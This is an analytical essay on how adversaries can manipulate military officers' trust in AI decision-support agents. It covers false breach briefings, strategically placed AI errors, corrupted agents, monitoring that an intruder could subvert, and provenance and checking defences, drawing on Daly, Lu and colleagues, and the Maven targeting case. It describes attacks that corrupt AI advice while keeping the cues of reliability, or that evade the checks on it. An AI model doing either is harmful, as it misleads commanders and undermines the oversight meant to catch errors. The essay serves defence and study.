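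Daly reports that Llinas and colleagues proposed a way to compare an operator's trust in a system with the system's actual trustworthiness. Officers can't observe trustworthiness directly, so they infer it from cues such as how predictable and reliable the agent seems. An attacker can therefore create misplaced trust by making the agent less trustworthy without changing those cues, or misplaced doubt by making a sound agent seem unreliable.

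The third phase of the programme tested whether the cause of a failure affects trust. Bisantz and Seong gave people a decision aid that could fail and either blamed sabotage, blamed a hardware or software fault, or gave no cause. In principle, sabotage should worry people more, because a saboteur will probably choose the worst moment. The abstract of *Assessment of operator trust in and utilization of automated decision aids* (2000) reports only "some support" for the theory behind the experiment, and Daly's summary says only that different causes may affect trust and use. Neither gives the size of any difference, so this is weak evidence that officers treat sabotage differently from a fault.

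### A breach that existed only on paper

Two later Air Force theses used simulated command tasks and got different results. According to Daly, Gregory Fields found in 2001 that a perceived information attack did not affect how much participants relied on the system. Many said they had been too busy to contact the source that could have verified suspicious information, or had forgotten that they could.

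Daly's experiment is the clearest test of discrediting. His 40 participants were Air Force officers studying for graduate degrees and a few officer cadets. In a simulation, they defended Malta as weapons directors, who guide fighters from a radar aircraft. Software recommended which aircraft to send against which target. Participants could accept a recommendation with one click, accept all current ones at once, or direct each aircraft by hand with at least three clicks.

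All participants trained with the software and then read a briefing. Half read that all systems were working. The other half read that an information attack had hit the system and that tests showed its recommendations had become about 15 percent less effective and reliable. Nobody had actually altered the software. Daly had wanted to manipulate the information during the game, but his computers weren't powerful enough. He also gave half of each group about two and a half times the workload of the other half.

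| Group (ten people each) | Trust before briefing (1 to 6) | Trust after the game | Advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light workload, no attack mentioned | 4.99 | 4.72 | 82% |
| Light workload, attack reported | 5.29 | 3.54 | 42% |
| Heavy workload, no attack mentioned | 5.00 | 4.90 | 84% |
| Heavy workload, attack reported | 4.93 | 3.38 | 62% |

When their workload was light, participants who read one paragraph about an attack used sound advice about half as often, and one accepted none of it. If the software was right 90 percent of the time and the participants 75 percent, as in the tampering example, a 15 percent loss of accuracy would have left the software at 76.5 percent, still slightly ahead. By those figures the participants overreacted, but nobody knows how accurate they were without the software.

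The two groups that had read about an attack trusted the software about equally little, but the busy group accepted its advice 20 percentage points more often. Daly thinks the busy group went back to the faster method to keep up. Like the swamped watch officer, they relied on a system they distrusted. The software was sound, so the extra reliance may well have helped, but it would have been dangerous if the attack had been real.

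Daly suggests that workload may also explain why Fields found no effect. Workload can be only part of the explanation, because Daly's busy participants still used 22 points less advice after reading about the attack. His briefing also told them plainly that the attack had affected the recommendations, whereas participants who only notice something odd have to work that out themselves.

A more serious limitation of the experiment is that the briefing mentioned both an enemy and a loss of reliability, so the results can't show which of them caused the doubt. A notice about an ordinary software fault with the same 15 percent loss might have caused as much. Daly also compared the groups' trust and use but not their scores, so the false alarm's effect on scores is unknown. The participants had no experience as weapons directors, and each group had only ten people. Even so, the differences between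 the groups that had and hadn't read about an attack were large enough that chance is unlikely to explain them.

### Choosing which mistakes people see

An adversary can discredit an agent with a false story or by causing a few real mistakes where people are sure to notice them. In *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust* (2023), Lu, Li and colleagues tested whether it matters which tasks an attacker targets.

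The researchers asked 225 online workers to identify birds in photographs, choosing among nine kinds. The workers first answered alone, then saw an AI's prediction and could change their answer. The AI normally got 96 percent right. In the first 16 tasks, the researchers altered five pictures so that the AI gave a wrong answer. They chose the five at random for some workers, and for others chose pictures that most people would feel sure about, judging by how strongly 179 people in an earlier test had agreed with one another. They did not alter the last ten pictures, and the AI got all of those right.

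In these last ten tasks, workers who had seen the AI fail on easy pictures gave the same final answer as the AI less often than workers who had seen it fail on random ones. The difference was statistically significant but small; the choice of tasks explained about 2 percent of the variation between workers. The difference in stated trust was smaller and could more easily have been chance (p = 0.07). When a worker's first answer differed from the AI's, Lu and colleagues found no significant difference in how often workers switched. It also made no detectable difference whether the AI's wrong answer was a random bird or the one it scored as least similar to the picture.

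People can judge an AI only on questions whose answers they know. If the agent calls a fishing boat a frigate while the commander is looking at the boat through binoculars, he will remember the mistake. He may never find out that the agent wrongly joined the tracks of two distant freighters. An attacker who wants to discredit an agent would therefore want errors that commanders can see, while one who wants commanders to follow bad advice would want errors that they can't check.

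The experiment can't show how much the attacks reduced reliance on the AI overall, because every group saw five of them, leaving no attack-free group for comparison. The workers also had no stake in the birds and no reason to think an enemy was involved.

Lu and colleagues then designed a program that estimates a person's current trust from whether they accept or reject advice, and decides whether another attack is worth the penalty for making it. It did at least as well as simpler strategies, with a clear advantage when the penalty was moderate. When the penalty was small, it did about as well as attacking every time, and when it was very large, about as well as never attacking. But the researchers tested the program on simulated people, whose behaviour they had partly modelled on the bird experiment. An enemy would also need to see which recommendations a commander accepts, and someone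 with that much access to a headquarters could probably do more harm in other ways.

### How fast trust falls and recovers

In Daly's experiment, participants who read about an attack lost about a third of their trust in one session, mostly because of a short text. Some failures reduce trust more than others. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people did a memory task with an automated aid and rated their trust in it after each of 40 rounds. When the aid failed, trust fell further if the person's final answer was also wrong. It also fell slightly further if the person had got the answer right without the aid, though that result was less certain. An agent's misjudgment of a ship would therefore probably reduce trust more if sailors boarded the ship than if the commander ignored the agent's advice.

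Damaged trust can recover. Daly summarises experiments by John Lee, Neville Moray and Bonnie Muir with a simulated chemical plant, in which operators' trust fell after they noticed a fault and then gradually recovered. Researchers know less about how people's behaviour changes during such a recovery. Fike, Wang and Bashir note in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* that many studies examine what creates trust in AI advice, but fewer examine how reliance adjusts afterwards.

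A commander could reasonably take longer to trust an agent again after an attack than after a fault. Suppose that after a breach the commander thinks it equally likely that the agent is sound (right 90 percent of the time) or that the enemy is tampering with a fifth of its advice (right 72 percent of the time). Each recommendation that the staff confirm as right multiplies the odds of tampering by 72/90, or 0.8. Ten correct recommendations lower the probability of tampering from 50 to about 10 percent. A single mistake then raises it to 23 percent, because mistakes are 2.8 times as likely from the corrupted agent. Even a sound agent makes one mistake in ten, so the commander will often have to rebuild some of that trust.

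Those ten confirmations may take days, since a staff seldom learns quickly what a ship was carrying. An intruder who knows about the checks can also leave the agent alone until they end, in which case ten correct answers are almost no evidence that he has gone. With a repaired sensor, no one is waiting for the checks to end, so there is good reason to trust it again sooner.

Doubt can also persist because an officer who stops using the agent no longer sees how often it is right. In Daly's simulation, the advice remained as good as before, but participants who had read about the attack still gave the software low ratings at the end. He measured trust only once after the briefing, so he could not tell whether it had begun to recover.

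### Suspicion

Much of the lasting damage from an attack is suspicion, which differs from distrust. An officer who distrusts the agent expects it to fail, while a suspicious officer doesn't know whether anything is wrong but thinks someone may be deceiving him and keeps looking for signs of it.

Distrust and suspicion lead to different behaviour. A watch officer who has seen the agent merge tracks badly for a year may ignore its merges and do the work by hand. Another officer, who has heard a rumour of a break-in, may still think the agent is probably sound. He uses it but compares every track with the radar, wonders why the screen froze for a second and has less attention for the ships he is tracking. Disproving the rumour may end his suspicion, but the first officer would need a better agent before he trusted its merges.

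Questionnaires can hide this difference. Daly reports that Jian and colleagues found trust and distrust to be opposite ends of one scale. Their questionnaire also covers suspicion of the system's intent, so both officers could get the same total score for different reasons.

Some suspicion is useful because it can lead someone to check in time. But checking takes time, as AFOSR, the US Air Force's office for basic research, recognised when it set up a research initiative on trust and suspicion in computer systems. Users who are not suspicious enough fail to report real intrusions, while those who are too suspicious report every harmless fault and waste investigators' time. If a headquarters has a hundred glitches a month and an intruder caused one of them, a staff that reports everything will catch the intruder but also produce 99 false leads, which would take 198 hours to investigate at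 two hours each. An attacker who wants the staff to follow a corrupted agent needs them to have no suspicion, but one who wants to slow them down benefits when they report every glitch.

### Why so little is public

No publicly documented case shows an enemy altering a commander's decision by changing their trust in decision-support software. There is little laboratory research either. *Position* (2025) surveyed 9,275 papers from 2021 to 2025 on attacks against AI and found only nine that dealt meaningfully with the people who use it. Most researchers in this field measure whether an attack fools the model. The review *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems* (2025) describes combining this work with research on how people process information as a future task.

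Armed forces have at least considered using these methods. Daly suggested that a perceived attack on an opponent's system, "whether actual or not", could make its operators use automation less and decide more slowly. Thompson (2021), a US Marine Corps captain, wrote a thesis on possible ways to influence military units' trust in AI. Both works are student theses, and neither shows that any state has tried this in a war.

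A successful attack might stay secret because the victim would not want to reveal which of its systems failed, and the attacker might want to use the same method again. The victim may also never find out. Corruption can leave traces in software or data, which investigators can find if they have a reason to look, but a commander's doubt leaves none. If a planted story leads him to reject a recommendation, the log will show only the rejection, and officers routinely reject recommendations for good reasons.

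Secrecy is a much less convincing explanation for the lack of known discrediting campaigns, because a story meant to frighten officers has to reach them. Who started the story and whether it changed any decision could still remain hidden. To find out whether it changed decisions, investigators would need a record of how often officers accepted the agent's advice before and after the story appeared, and how often that advice was right.

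## Keeping trust accurate under attack

Armed forces should try to keep commanders' trust in an agent accurate rather than high. If a defence makes officers doubt good and bad advice equally, it slows the headquarters down without helping them tell the two apart.

### Knowing where information came from

A provenance record stays with a piece of information and lists its source, its date and every person or program that has processed it. The record for the freighter's six-hour gap would show which receiver lost the signal and that software had matched the gap to this ship. An officer who doubted the 80 percent could see within seconds that the figure depended on one automated match.

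Such records might have prevented both of this year's known errors. The officers preparing to board the Chinese ship would have seen that a chatbot had helped write the report. At Minab, the imagery behind the target was seven years old, according to a *New York Times* report cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool with no link to the official target database, so a provenance system would have needed to connect the two. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years behind schedule.

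Records can also be false. A cryptographic signature can show the source of a radar reading and that nobody has changed it since, but false readings from a hacked radar would also carry a valid signature. An attacker who can edit the records could make an invented track look well sourced, or delete the sources of a genuine track so that staff reject it.

A label that only reads "AI-generated" may have little effect. The West Point cadets reacted much more to reading that an adviser was well tested than to whether it was an AI or a human. A more useful label would list what nobody has checked, for example "chatbot draft, cargo manifest not opened". But the cadets reacted to the description they read even though it was uninformative, so a false label could work as well as a true one. Labels also become less useful as AI spreads. If 95 of every 100 reports carry one, officers will probably stop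 noticing it, and they may assume a person carefully wrote the other five.

### A scorecard for AI systems

US intelligence agencies have nine standards for analysts' reports, including how well a report identifies its sources, explains its uncertainty and considers alternatives. In 2019, a team from government and industry turned them into a checklist for AI systems, the Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST). Users rate a system from one to four on each standard, for a total between 9 and 36.

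In *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2023) tested whether systems designed to score well also earn more trust and lead to better work. They built full and bare versions of two programs. Facewise checked whether two photographs showed the same person, and only its full version displayed the AI's confidence and details of its training data. READIT summarised documents for an investigation, and its full version also let users open the originals. 146 US airport security officers used Facewise, and 23 intelligence analysts from the Department of Homeland Security used READIT.

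| | Facewise, full | Facewise, bare | READIT, full | READIT, bare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard total | 26.5 | 21.0 | 27.8 | 19.9 |
| Trust rating | 4.62 | 4.18 | 5.11 | 4.42 |
| Performance | 77% correct | 75% correct | 2.82 (report score) | 3.33 (report score) |

The full versions got higher MAST ratings, and people who rated a system highly also tended to trust it more. The difference in trust between versions was statistically significant for Facewise on the questionnaire shown here, but not on a second one. For READIT it was not significant on either, though the groups were very small. Neither program's full version led to significantly better work, and security officers took two seconds longer on each pair of photographs with the full version of Facewise.

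The Facewise algorithm was right about 60 percent of the time on the difficult half of the pairs and over 95 percent on the easy half, or about 78 percent overall. Officers who used it did no better than they would have by accepting all its answers. Salehi and colleagues, who include two of MAST's developers, acknowledge that they did not test whether trust matched the system's performance.

MAST is therefore a reasonable list of what a system should show its users, but a high score is weak evidence that they will know when to trust it. An attacker who corrupted the full version of Facewise would also benefit from the extra trust users had in it because of its display.

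### Independent second sources

A second source is useful only if it can be right when the agent is wrong. Suppose the agent and a coastguard lookout each misidentify one ship in ten. If their mistakes are independent, they will both be wrong about only one ship in a hundred. If the lookout takes the ship's name from the agent's display, they will both be wrong about one in ten, and the lookout's agreement is no extra evidence that the agent is right.

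According to The Decoder, people reviewed the Minab building several times, but nobody updated the database. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that a closer comparison of satellite images or an internet search could have revealed the school. Some targeting experts hope that software will compare target lists with public maps and send any mismatch to a person. This seems promising because the people who make public maps do not rely on military databases, so their mistakes should have different causes.

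An enemy can edit a public map. If software automatically removed every site labelled as a school on the map from a target list, the enemy could protect its missile depots by labelling them as schools. A person should therefore investigate when sources conflict, although an enemy could create dozens of conflicts to keep the staff busy. If three chatbots have all read the same false document, asking them is a much weaker check than asking three independent sources.

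### What checking costs

Suppose an agent makes 40 recommendations an hour and 10 percent of them, or four, are wrong. The staff spend six minutes checking each recommendation and catch 80 percent of the errors. They catch 3.2 errors an hour and miss 0.8, or 2 percent of all recommendations. Checking all 40 takes 240 minutes of work every hour, so it needs four people working without a break.

The checks work only if the checkers use information that the error has not affected. If an enemy has corrupted the ship-tracking data and the checkers look at the same data, everything will seem to match.

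| Errors that come from data the checkers also use | Errors caught per hour | Errors missed per hour | Recommendations wrong and undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 0.8 | 2% |
| Half | 1.6 | 2.4 | 6% |
| All | 0 | 4 | 10% |

In the last row, the headquarters still pays for four checkers and believes that only 2 percent of recommendations are wrong. It would be better off without the checks, because officers would then expect 10 percent to be wrong.

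A headquarters receives forty AI recommendations an hour, four of them wrong, and its only checker can examine ten. He catches 80 percent of the errors in the recommendations he examines. If he picks the ten at random, he will catch 0.8 errors an hour on average, leaving 8 percent of the forty recommendations wrong. If he can pick ten that contain half of the errors, he will leave 6 percent wrong. An enemy who learns how he chooses will hide false tracks among the thirty he doesn't check, so he should pick some of the ten at random.

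Real systems may make many more mistakes than the one in this example. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven identifies objects with roughly 60 percent accuracy. If 40 percent of the recommendations were wrong, the same four checkers would miss 3.2 errors an hour, or 8 percent of all recommendations. This comparison is rough because identifying an object is only one step towards recommending what to do about it.

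### Practising with a bad agent, and with none

Officers can learn an agent's faults in exercises before they meet them in a crisis. After several days of good advice, instructors make the agent join the wrong tracks or leave a dangerous ship off its list, then show the officers which errors they missed. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had too little of this kind of practice.

There is some evidence that letting people see an aid fail during training helps. In a 2008 laboratory experiment by Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey, 24 people used an automated aid to diagnose faults in a simulated spacecraft life-support system. Those who had seen the aid fail in training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not always enough. Rewards and immediate feedback also helped Shaw and Nave's participants reject a chatbot's wrong answers. None of these people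 were commanders, and none faced an enemy trying to find a fault they hadn't practised.

The training can also backfire. If half of the agent's advice in exercises is wrong, officers may learn to distrust an agent that is actually right nine times out of ten. The lessons will go out of date quickly if the Pentagon meets Hegseth's target of deploying new models within 30 days of release. An enemy would also like to see the exercise scripts, because officers are less likely to recognise faults the scripts leave out.

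In a fallback drill, the staff switch the agent off and sort the two hundred ships by hand. The US Naval Academy revived a similar fallback skill in 2015 when it resumed teaching navigation by the stars, partly because an enemy might interfere with satellite navigation. One hour a week without the agent would be only 0.6 percent of the time in a headquarters that works around the clock.

Drills also show how accurate the staff are without the agent, which a commander needs to know before deciding whether to abandon a suspect agent. As in the earlier tampering example, the less accurate the staff are, the more tampering he should tolerate before abandoning the agent.

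A rule to switch the agent off after any suspected breach would be dangerous, because an enemy could then disable it with a rumour. It would be safer to stop only the function under suspicion, such as track merging, and to agree beforehand what evidence would justify stopping the rest.

### People and machines checking each other

Desclaux proposes that people and machines monitor each other's performance. Officers would compare the agent's advice with what later happened, while software would check for signs that officers were no longer paying attention. The log would already contain some of these signs. For example, an officer who approves twenty recommendations in two minutes has probably not read them, so the software could prompt him to open the tracks before approving the next one.

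Staff could also use the same log to detect a successful attempt to discredit the agent. If officers' acceptance of its advice fell from 80 to 40 percent the day after a story about a break-in, while its accuracy stayed the same, someone should tell the commander. Daly's participants reacted roughly like this to a briefing about an attack that had never happened. In a real headquarters, though, the staff may not learn how accurate the agent was until weeks later.

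An intruder who controls both the agent and the monitoring software could make an officer who keeps catching the agent's mistakes look exhausted. The monitor should therefore run separately from the agent, and a person should decide how to respond to its warnings. The monitoring log would also be valuable to an enemy because it would collect in one place the record of whether people accept advice. In Lu and colleagues' simulations, the attacker used that information to choose when to strike. Desclaux offers no experiment comparing these risks with the benefits.

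### The changes to Maven after Minab

The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives the fullest account so far of Maven's role, based on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation. The site was entered into Maven with an outdated classification as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven recommended it as one of the targets for the first day. Some staff at US Central Command, which carried out the attack, expected Maven to flag outdated information, though it is unclear why. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

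This is better evidence of overtrust than was available in the spring, because some staff were relying on a check that Maven apparently did not perform. It does not show that the officers who approved the school as a target made this mistake.

Palantir has since added functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target, look for reasons to disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the functions have already caught some anomalies. This is weak evidence, since the source is anonymous and gave no figures, and it doesn't show how many bad targets the functions miss. It is also unclear whether they use any data beyond the database that was wrong about Minab. If they don't, they may be little better than checkers who use the same corrupted data. Officers now have more reason to expect Maven to catch stale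 information, so they may look for it less themselves.

### The rules

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. According to the Department of War, the 2023 version requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that weapons have proved reliable under realistic conditions. The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so an agent that only ranks suspicious ships largely falls outside it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. This could bring much more decision support under the directive.

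On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The aim, as quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to Hegseth a week later, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The 90 days ended on 3 September, but a Military Times report on a congressional hearing that month still cited the 2023 version, so the Pentagon may have missed the deadline.

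The Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the new text describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. The text warns that relying on AI alone raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. People who only monitor a system are especially likely to lose track of what it is doing, so this change would make accurate trust harder to maintain.

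Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy by October 2024. Kahn and colleagues quote its clause on training, under which people who use or approve the use of military AI should learn enough about its capabilities and limits to make sound judgements and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". The clause does not mention algorithm aversion, though learning what a system does well should also reduce unjustified doubt. NATO's 2021 strategy on AI has six principles: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Traceability supports provenance records, and governability includes being able to switch off a system that misbehaves. Neither document sets a numerical standard, such as the share of planted errors that officers must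 catch, so a headquarters could endorse both without knowing whether its commanders' trust is accurate.

At the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's September hearing, after her warning that an approval button does not prove control, Mysyshyn called for tests under realistic time pressure that also show whether operators can interrupt the system and whether investigators can trace its decisions. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties state whether AI was involved. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, called for data on how often AI-assisted systems identify targets correctly. His proposal would probably help commanders most, because they can't calibrate their trust without knowing how often the agent has been right.

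### Speed and verification

According to *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026), Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI helps leaders make "the right decisions faster than the enemy" while a human always makes the final decision. Speed matters because a headquarters that needs hours to find a mobile missile launcher may strike an empty field after the launcher has fired. Software can also free people for other work. Kahn and colleagues report that twenty people using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell that needed more than two thousand during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Slow human review does not guarantee accuracy either, since the school stayed on the target list for years. Software that compared satellite images every month might have removed it before the war.

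Critics reply that the time saved has not gone into checking. Defense One (2026) argues that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate each step. Before the war, the Pentagon cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. None of them reviewed the Minab site. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early use of Maven in Somalia reduced civilian harm. In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, Brian Hudson (2026) argues that grave civilian harm should trigger a mandatory pause and an independent audit.

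The September hearing opened with an example of the value of hesitating before firing. In Kirkuk in 2004, the American squad leader Nick Ellison came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He did not know they were celebrating their brother's wedding, but he made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and ordered his soldiers to hold fire.

For fixed targets, the critics have the better argument. The 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran come to about 42 an hour, close to the rate in the checking example. Checking each target for six minutes would have taken 100 hours, or about thirteen eight-hour shifts. Even two hours on each would have taken only 250 shifts, and because buildings do not move, the staff could have done much of this work before the war.

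Speed matters much more when the target is moving or attacking. The Patriot crew had about a minute, so almost all the checking had to happen beforehand, in testing and training. The freighter allows more time. If the helicopter needs 35 minutes to reach it and the commander runs a six-minute check before launching, he must start the check with at least 41 minutes left. He can also launch at once and check during the flight, because he can still recall the helicopter before the boarding, which can't be undone.

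An enemy who knows these times could time a false warning to arrive with 36 minutes left, so that the commander feels he has to launch immediately. The staff should therefore decide in advance which checks must be complete before anyone boards, however late the warning comes. For the freighter, one check should be to open the two track segments and compare the times.
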